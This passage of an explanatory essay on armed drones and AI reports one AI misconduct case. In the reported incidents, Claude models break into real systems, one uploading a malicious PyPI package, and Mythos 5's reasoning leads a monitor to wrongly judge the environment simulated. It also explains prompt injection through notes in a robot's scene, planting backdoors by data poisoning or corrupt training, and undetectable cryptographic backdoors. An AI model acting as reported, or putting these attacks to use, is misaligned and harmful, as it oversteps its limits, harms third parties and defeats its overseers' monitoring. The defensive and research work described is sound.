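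In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used simpler, unoptimised notes. They photographed a robot arm's workspace with a note on the table and asked three models to plan a sorting task. Over 5,670 trials, including controls, the notes succeeded 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 29 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 per cent against Qwen3-VL-32B. Ordinary-looking labels never worked, but notes that claimed to come from an operator, a control system or a safety authority worked 57 to 80 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. In 99.9 per cent of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read the text correctly but wrongly treated it as authoritative.

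Three simple defences worked well against the same notes. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o and almost zero for the others. Asking the model to check its plan in a separate query cut the rate to 4.1 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.9 per cent for Gemini. Blanking out all text in the image before passing it to the model stopped every attack. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test these defences against notes designed to get around them.

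Blanking out text also removes signs that a vehicle should obey. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out that the same words can direct a vehicle around a roadblock or over a cliff. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, and found that the models either ignored useful signs or followed harmful ones. Six existing defences discarded too many useful signs. Their own design uses one component to describe the scene and another to decide whether to rely on the sign. It kept more than 95 per cent of helpful signs and let about 3 per cent of misleading ones succeed. A weapon faces a similar choice with a sign marking a hospital. Ignoring a true sign could kill patients, while trusting every sign would let an enemy protect an ammunition store by painting a hospital marking on it.

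### Keeping orders apart from observations

A stricter remedy uses ordinary software to separate orders from observations. Suppose a language model plans for the imaginary drone, and every attack command must state a search area, a target type and a position. The software records where each value came from. It accepts the area and target type only from a signed order, but can accept the position from the camera. If the model takes a different area from a sign seen by the camera, the software rejects the command.

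Restricting where each value in a command may come from holds up better than looking for suspicious text. *AutoDojo* (2026) attacks software agents by rewriting an injected instruction until it gets past whatever defence is in place. If the owner retrains a detector on these attacks, AutoDojo searches again for wording that the new detector misses. The strongest defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, both restrict where values come from.

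Even with the restriction, the permitted observations can be false. The drone has to use its camera to decide whether a vehicle is of the type in the order, so misleading lettering on a civilian car can still cause a wrongful attack. A friendly scout drone may also read an enemy sign and radio the words back in an authenticated report. The authentication tag proves only that the scout sent the report, so the software has to keep those words marked as an observation at every step.

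Blocking false observations can also leave the system without current information. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) tested a language model that schedules a drone swarm. Checking where data came from and comparing it with other sensors' readings brought the attack success rate close to zero, but performance could still get worse because the system replaced rejected data with old data. Adding better recovery methods kept the degradation ratio to 1.02 and 1.08 against two attackers who adapted to the defence (1 would mean no degradation).

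### When the trusted instruction is false

Separating orders from observations assumes that statements in the trusted channel are true. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which this assumption failed. Its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

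In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic later edited the evidence in the record and re-ran the model from points within it. Clearer signs of a real system made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

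In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now attributes them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

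No enemy was involved, and the models were attacking computers rather than flying drones. But an armed drone could receive the same false statement if someone left its software in exercise mode, and a rule that it must trust orders over its own observations would make the mistake harder to correct. The owner can install a physical interlock that keeps the warhead safe whenever the software is in exercise mode, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

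Explicit limits would help too. None of the instructions in the four incidents stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

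## Could the model have been corrupted before it was deployed?

An enemy who can influence a model's training can plant a weakness instead of relying on a trained opponent to find an accidental one. By poisoning the training data, the enemy can give the imaginary drone a backdoor, so that it passes every test and flies dozens of normal missions, then attacks its own side when the trigger appears.

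In language models, a few hundred poisoned training examples have been enough to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If the enemy supplied only the data, the owner can in principle work out the trigger, but a contractor who controls the training can sometimes leave a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Two recent monitors caught most triggered behaviour in games, but only one was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked.

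### Ways in

An enemy can influence a model that learns from combat footage by changing how its own vehicles look. Suppose it paints a white stripe on its plywood decoys, and the drone's owner collects the footage and correctly labels them as decoys. If the model learns that a stripe means a decoy, the enemy can paint stripes on real tanks so that the drone mistakes them for decoys. A search for forged images or wrong labels would find nothing, because the images are genuine and the labels are correct. No confirmed case of this has become public.

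Footage from captured enemy drones is riskier still, because the enemy recorded it and may have wanted it to be found. A system that retrains frequently, like Scaleout's, would spread any damage quickly.

An enemy could also corrupt the training data away from the battlefield. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers take much of their data from the public web, and cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Developers also hire contractors to supply data for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, and an enemy could infiltrate those contractors. Researchers know less about how practical such infiltration would be.

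Some owners don't train the model themselves. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who downloads a finished model or buys one from a contractor, and lacks the resources to retrain it. An attacker can also insert a backdoor after training by changing the model's weights directly. Signed updates prevent this only if the change comes after the signing.

### A policy that wins until the trigger appears

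Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, define a backdoored policy as two policies in one:

π(*s*) = π_fail(*s*) if the trigger is present, and π_win(*s*) otherwise,

where *s* is the state that the policy observes. π_win is a well-trained policy that pursues the owner's goal. π_fail is a policy that loses, either by acting badly at random or by failing as fast as it can.

If the imaginary drone had a learned policy, π_fail could be a dive into the ground. It could also be an attack on the nearest friendly vehicle, since the owner would count that as a worse failure than a crash. Yu and colleagues' broader definition directly covers such an attack, because it lets the triggered policy follow whatever behaviour the attacker chose.

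A recogniser can have a backdoor of the same form. It gives the correct class until the trigger appears, then gives the class the attacker chose. A sound policy may then attack a friendly lorry because the recogniser has classified it as a tank.

The trigger can be a patch of pixels in the image or an opponent's movement. In an attack called BackdooRL, the opponent makes a particular series of moves and the victim's policy starts to lose. Guo and Huang tested series of 5 to 20 steps. A trigger like this would suit an enemy in combat because it requires no access to the drone and no mark that soldiers might photograph and report. Anyone reviewing the footage would see only a vehicle turning, stopping and reversing. Unlike the adversaries that beat KataGo, the enemy also wouldn't need thousands of practice games to find a weakness, because it chose the weakness itself.

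### How little poison is enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 were not. The largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of their training text.

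Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Souly and colleagues didn't test target recognisers, but if these behave in the same way, collecting a hundred times as many images would not make the enemy's job a hundred times harder. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and attacking one type of vehicle in one situation might take more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

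Adding clean data can also bring out a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, a copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

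Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task (writing numbers) with the trigger (the name). Training then links the hidden behaviour to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out that link, which leaves the name. In a simple statistical model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*p + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*c)),

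where *n*p and *n*c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and *q* measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 per cent, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3.

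Most of these experiments used language models, but one used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then put the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had not poisoned, and the network classified 9.8 per cent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training helped the backdoor spread to these new digits, raising the figure to 60.5 per cent. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean images.

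An owner might check each unit's footage by training a separate trial model on it. Clarke and colleagues show that this check could miss a backdoor, because footage that seems harmless by itself might produce one only when the owner merges it with clean footage from other units. The owner therefore also has to test the model trained on the merged footage.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Engineers usually test a recogniser on images that they kept out of training. If the trigger turns up by chance in one image in a million, a test with 10,000 images has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Even if the test does include it, the model may still score 99.99 per cent, and the engineers have no reason to treat that one error differently from any other.

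Movement triggers are similarly hard to find in field trials. If an opponent has five possible moves at each step and the trigger is a series of ten, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible series. Soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise are unlikely to perform the right one by accident, though they would be more likely to perform a short series of common manoeuvres.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

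A more thorough inspection can fail too, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which nobody has proved. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the corrupted model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. They describe three ways to construct such backdoors.

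| Backdoor | Models it applies to | Who cannot detect it | Problem that must be hard | Does the assumption still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | Someone who can run the model but not read it | Reversing a one-way function | Yes |
| Lattice | Networks with one layer of random cosine features | Someone with all the weights and training data | Finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices | Yes |
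| Clique | Networks with one layer of random ReLU units | Someone with all the weights and training data | Finding a planted clique | Yes |

To build the signature backdoor, the trainer adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature, and overrides the model's answer when the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input that triggers the override, even after reading all the weights, although someone who reads them might notice the checker.

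This attack requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Digital signatures also depend on them, so if one-way functions did not exist, owners could not use signatures to secure their updates either. The weaknesses in current cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in their joint statement affect particular algorithms, and a corrupt trainer could use a different one.

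A signature backdoor would be awkward to use against a camera, because the enemy would have to get an exact string of digits through rain, distance and a cheap lens. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the signature tolerate some noise. A policy that receives digital reports over the radio would be an easier target.

The lattice backdoor is planted in a network that computes many features of the form cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*)), where *x* is the input and *g* and *b* are meant to be random. The network adds these features up using trained weights, and the sign of the total decides the answer. A corrupt trainer chooses vectors *g* that look random but whose dot product with a secret vector *k* is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every feature and therefore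 the answer.

An inspector trying to detect the regularity would have to solve a problem as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a separate quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make cryptography faster. The lattice backdoor doesn't depend on those patterns. Anthropic said that its other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). A review group of cryptographers agreed that those papers strengthen the theory, according to *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the backdoor paper, said that even for structured lattices, the attack matters only in a world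 with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more" (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

The clique backdoor hides a pattern in the random starting weights of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Finding the pattern is at least as hard as the planted clique problem. Imagine a million people, any two of whom know each other with probability one half. The largest group who all know one another would have just over 30 members. Now suppose someone secretly introduces the members of a larger group to each other. The problem is to find that group. Known efficient methods can do so when its size is around the square root of the population, here 1,000. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that no efficient method is known for groups that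 grow more slowly than the square root. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds new encryption on a stronger form of the conjecture that no such method exists.

The lattice and clique backdoors apply to much simpler networks than a drone's recogniser, which has many layers that all change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors can survive further training. Still, their work means that passing an inspection cannot by itself prove that an untrusted contractor's model is free of backdoors.

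### What poisoned data alone cannot do

An enemy who can only poison the training labels has less power than a corrupt trainer. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that label poisoning cannot produce a backdoor with cryptographic protection. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

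Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a trigger that depended on a list of 16 numbers. When only one secret position in the list mattered, the attacker's model separated triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. Accuracy for both stayed near 50 per cent, about the level of chance, when all 16 positions mattered.

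The proof doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised to carry the secret. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger. In a war, the defender may get its first examples only after its own column has been destroyed.

### Records of data and training

A provenance record lists where each image came from, who labelled it, and which images and software went into each version of the model. If the owner signs each entry, nobody can change it later without detection. But the record of the striped decoys would still be accurate, because the deception took place in front of the camera. Records are more useful after someone discovers the trick, since the owner can then identify every model trained on the bad footage and retrain those models without it.

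The owner could also demand proof that a contractor ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Cryptographic methods for this exist, though they take considerably more computing than the training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this proof is not enough, because a contractor can plant their lattice and clique backdoors while running the agreed program on the agreed data, by tampering only with the random numbers. The owner therefore has to supply those numbers or generate them jointly with parties who won't all cheat. This works when a contractor provides only computing power, but it is much harder when the owner is also paying the contractor to design the training.

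Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this. For example, if one unit's cameras stamp a logo in the corner of every frame, the logo could become a trigger.

### Inspecting the model

An owner can search the finished model for a trigger instead of checking the data. In one method, trigger inversion, the owner looks for a small change that makes many different inputs produce the same suspicious output. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI on hidden backdoors. It involved evaluation teams from the standards institute NIST and three other research organisations (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

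Inversion works best on simple triggers. Kaneko used a method called Piccolo on language models whose backdoor required one or more secret strings to appear together. With one or two strings, Piccolo's labels were as useful to the defender as perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

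Guo and Huang also tried an attack in which the corrupt supplier adds an "if" statement that hands control to a separate, losing policy when the trigger appears, instead of training the backdoor into the original policy. The inversion methods they tested did no better than chance against it. These methods had no access to the software's code, and an owner who has access might find the "if" statement by reading it.

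Retraining a suspect policy without finding the trigger does not reliably fix it either. Yu and colleagues tested this in the runner-and-blocker game that Gleave and colleagues also used. A trigger cut a backdoored policy's win rate from 48.7 to 18.3 per cent, and retraining raised it only to 27.7 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a corrupt trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that standard retraining leaves unchanged.

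### Watching the policy at work

BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard are runtime monitors that look for the strange behaviour a trigger causes, so they don't need to know the trigger.

At each step, BehaviorGuard takes the probability *p* that the policy gives to each possible action and compares it with that action's mean μ and standard deviation σ in clean runs. Its drift score for single-player games is

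½ Σ ((*p* − μ)/σ)²,

summed over the actions. If the score exceeds the level that 95 per cent of clean steps stay below for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the policy's action, half the time, with the usual action for that moment in a clean run. If clean steps were independent, five false alarms in a row would happen about three times in ten million. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the true rate is probably higher. For a drone that makes a decision every 30 milliseconds at 20 metres per second, five steps take only 3 metres of flight.

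Yu and colleagues tested it on backdoored policies in several games. The first two rows below show points, and the other rows show the percentage of games won.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Runner and blocker | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo wrestling | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Cooperative team (QMIX) | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |

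SHINE, an older method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, did about as well as BehaviorGuard against ordinary attacks, but it took nearly seven hours in the single-player games, while BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes. Against an attack designed to keep the policy's rewards looking normal, SHINE recovered 72 per cent of the lost performance and BehaviorGuard recovered all of it.

Those recoveries depend on the games being repetitive. BehaviorGuard looks up its replacement action by time step, which makes sense in Pong, where one round resembles the next. A drone has no usual action for a given second of a mission. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or an updated policy may require a new baseline, and both are constant in Ukraine's drone war.

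PolicyGuard needs less access to the policy because it uses only the states and the actions taken. It first records 20,000 episodes in an environment without triggers and fits a Gaussian process to them. This is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, and the uncertainty is higher for behaviour unlike the recordings. During operation, PolicyGuard joins the current episode so far to the endings of recorded episodes and averages the resulting uncertainties, leaving out the extremes. It flags the step as suspicious if the average is high.

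Guo and Huang measured how often PolicyGuard scores a triggered step higher than a normal one. This figure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Over seven games, it averaged 0.856 for triggers in the image and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's movement. Against the "if" statement, PolicyGuard scored 0.868 and 0.878.

These scores are good for research, but in a weapon they would mean too many false alarms. In one test on Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75 per cent of triggered steps and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of normal ones. At 33 decisions a second, that is more than three false alarms a second. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms would be real. Requiring several alarms in a row, as BehaviorGuard does, would reduce the false alarms. But combat constantly produces situations that nobody recorded in advance, and PolicyGuard's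 measure of uncertainty cannot distinguish a new situation from a planted trigger.

### Attackers who know the defence

Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work, so BehaviorGuard's results apply only to attackers who don't know about it. Guo and Huang tested an attacker who knew about PolicyGuard in two of their seven games. The attacker used PolicyGuard's statistical model to choose harmful actions that looked normal, adding noise to the victim's usual actions until the model's uncertainty matched that of clean play.

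The attack largely failed. The backdoor did not take hold with up to 40 per cent of the training poisoned. Above that it worked, but the policy played noticeably worse without the trigger and the uncertainty rose well above normal. This is encouraging, but it covers one strategy in two simulated games, and a game is a favourable place to test it because losing at sumo usually requires doing something a good wrestler would not do.

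A drone can do terrible harm with an ordinary action, because it dives on a vehicle in every successful mission. Suppose a backdoor in the recogniser makes a friendly lorry register as a tank. The policy then behaves as it should towards a tank, and a monitor that receives the recogniser's report instead of the raw image has nothing unusual to detect. Randomised smoothing, described earlier, still gives its guarantee when the recogniser is corrupt, because the proof assumes nothing about how the recogniser works. But the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the image, and an enemy who knows this can choose a larger trigger, such as a painted door. The owner would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the corrupted model, such as a second recogniser that other people trained on different data, or a fixed limit on where the drone may attack.

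## Can it keep track of friendly forces under attack?

Even with sound software, genuine orders and an accurate position, a drone may correctly identify a lorry but not which side it belongs to. A valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query almost certainly comes from a friend, but there is no equivalent signal to confirm an enemy. An enemy can also block friends' replies without breaking their encryption, and a weapon that treats any vehicle that doesn't reply as hostile will then attack its own side.

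Armed forces have shot down their own aircraft without hostile interference. Investigators mostly blamed losses in 2003 and 2024 on faulty equipment, poor coordination and crews who expected an attack.

### Challenge and reply

An IFF interrogator sends a coded challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft or vehicle replies. Early transponders replied to any correctly formed challenge. In the Second World War, Britain built a device called Perfectos that triggered the transponders of German aircraft so that Mosquitos could home in on the replies.

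Modern systems encrypt the exchange. In simplified form, the interrogator sends a fresh number *c* along with proof that it holds a shared secret key *K*. The transponder checks the proof and replies with *r* = F(*K*, *c*), where F is a function like the one that makes the tags on commands. The fresh number prevents replay, as the counter does on the command link. An enemy could guess a short reply, since four bits have only 16 possible values, but the interrogator can repeat the challenge. The enemy would guess five such replies in a row about once in a million attempts.

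Mode 4, the encrypted mode that coalition forces used in Iraq in 2003, works on this principle. Most NATO members began replacing it with Mode 5 around 2016. Mode 5 has stronger cryptography and ties each exchange to the time of day, so recorded signals soon become useless. It also spreads its signal over a wider band, making the signal harder to jam or intercept. A Mode 5 transponder can report its position as well as its identity, and can answer a final challenge before a shot is fired even if its crew has set it to standby.

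An enemy can still try a relay. Its lorry receives the drone's challenge, passes it by radio to a real friend, and sends back the friend's valid reply. But radio signals travel 300 metres per microsecond, so if the friend is 3 kilometres from the lorry, the detour adds at least 20 microseconds and makes the lorry seem at least 3 kilometres farther away than it is. An interrogator that also measures the lorry's distance by radar can reject the reply. Timing doesn't expose a captured transponder, so armies change the keys often, and a friend's transponder stops replying if it misses the latest change.

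A friend may also be silent because its transponder is broken, its crew has switched it off to avoid detection, or an enemy is jamming the exchange.

### What silence means

Suppose that 80 per cent of the imaginary drone's contacts, the objects it detects, are friends. Suppose also that 95 per cent of friends reply and that no enemy can. Out of 100 contacts, 76 are friends that reply, 4 are friends that don't, and 20 are enemies, which are all silent. A silent contact therefore has a 4 in 24 chance of being friendly, or about 17 per cent.

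Now suppose jamming cuts the share of friends that reply to 60 per cent. There are then 32 silent friends and still 20 other silent contacts, so the probability that a silent contact is friendly is 32/52, or about 62 per cent. Firing on silent contacts would now mostly hit friends, even though the enemy has broken no code and sent no false message. The replies that arrive are as trustworthy as before.

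In general, if *a* is the share of contacts that are friends and *r* is the share of friends that reply,

P(friend, given silence) = *a*(1 − *r*) / (*a*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *a*).

More than half of the silent contacts are friends once *r* falls below 2 − 1/*a*, which is 75 per cent in this example.

| Friends that reply | Silent friends per 100 contacts | Other silent contacts | Chance that a silent contact is friendly |
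|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 75% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 60% | 32 | 20 | 62% |
| 20% | 64 | 20 | 76% |

The other 20 contacts may not all be enemies. If half of them are civilians, only 10 of the 24 silent contacts (42 per cent) are enemies even without jamming, so a rule to fire on silent contacts would hit the wrong people more often than not. With jamming, 10 of the 52 silent contacts (19 per cent) are enemies.

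An owner can watch for jamming by regularly challenging friendly units whose positions are known. If many of them stop replying, silence is no longer useful evidence that a unit isn't friendly. An enemy can get around this check by aiming a small jammer at one column, so that only that column stops replying.

### Position reports, markings and recognition

Friendly vehicles can also report where they are. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) mentions that the US Army was increasing its work on one such system, Blue Force Tracking, after the invasion of Iraq. Ships and aircraft exchange positions over Link 16, a military data network.

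A position report becomes less useful with age. If a vehicle reported its position *t* seconds ago with an error of up to *e* metres, and can drive at up to *v* metres per second, it may now be anywhere within *e* + *vt* metres of the reported position. With an error of 10 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second, a two-minute-old report places the vehicle somewhere in a circle with a radius of 1,810 metres, an area of about 10 square kilometres. The circle keeps growing while an enemy jams new reports. If the drone holds fire throughout the circle, it also spares any enemy vehicles there, but if it discards old reports, it loses track of the friendly vehicle. False navigation signals can also mislead a friendly vehicle into sending an authenticated report of the wrong position.

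Visual markings need no radio, but anyone can copy them. Ukrainian soldiers wore yellow armbands early in the Russian invasion and later switched to blue to keep Russians from infiltrating their ranks. Armbands are also too small for most drones to detect. A band 10 centimetres wide spans one pixel at 100 metres, assuming the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier.

A learned recogniser can help if the two sides use different equipment. In the jammed example, with 32 silent friends, suppose the other 20 contacts are all enemy vehicles. If the recogniser labels 90 per cent of enemy vehicles and 5 per cent of friendly ones as hostile, it picks out on average 18 enemies and 1.6 friends. The chance that a silent contact labelled hostile is friendly falls from 62 to 8 per cent. But Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks. If the recogniser labels 90 per cent of the vehicles on both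 sides as hostile, the chance stays at 62 per cent. Altered paintwork can also undo the benefit.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first case. On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The computer also treated the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

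The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot crew could not check Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because the battery did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The ministry's board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

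*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM) concluded the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures. Eleven days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

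The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to fix it permanently. It also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. By the formula above, more than 99.97 per cent of friends would have had to reply for a silent contact to be more likely a missile than a friend. If one sortie in 1,000 had been silent, there would have been about 41 silent friendly flights, compared with nine missiles.

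Neither inquiry blamed Iraqi interference. The board criticised largely automatic operation by crews who had learned to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control. According to an Army briefing quoted by Government Executive, 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the crews' ability to track other air traffic. The Patriot's classification criteria were written rules, but replacing them with a learned classifier would not have solved the problem if silence still counted as evidence of hostility and friendly aircraft still outnumbered missiles by thousands to one.

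In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy missile site.

### The Gettysburg and Tower 22

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had fired at the carrier group that night, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

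The Navy's investigators found faults in two identification systems. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening and that IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew on watch did not know IFF wasn't working. A missing IFF reply is weak evidence at best, and it is no evidence when the interrogating side cannot receive or display replies properly.

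The crew was also slow to correct the mistake. A voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships. The War Zone reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis, the combat system these ships use.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's published summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the confusion to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and too little readiness among the cruiser's crew to challenge a mistake. The Houthi attack put the crew under strain, but the summary does not blame the enemy for the confusion.

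A defender can also mistake an enemy for a friend. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two officials who said the troops may have confused the drone with an American one returning at the same time. Within about a week, the military's initial assessment had undermined this account. Officials told The Washington Post (*Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*) that the drone probably flew too low to detect and that the base had no weapon able to shoot it down.

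The Army's full investigation revised the account again. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that an unknown object did appear on a screen about four minutes before the explosion, but the watch team and its camera were following the American drone as it landed. This suggests that the team more likely overlooked the enemy drone than mistook it for a friendly one. None of these accounts says that the attackers timed their drone to arrive with the American one.

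### Two cases from 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that one Kuwaiti pilot mistakenly fired three missiles at the jets.

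It was unclear whether the F-15s had their IFF switched on. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot said that a pilot who receives no friendly code should identify the other aircraft by eye, and that a missing code does not justify attacking an aircraft that shows no hostile intent. The silence example supports this procedure, but identifying an aircraft by eye takes time and brings the pilot closer to a possible enemy.

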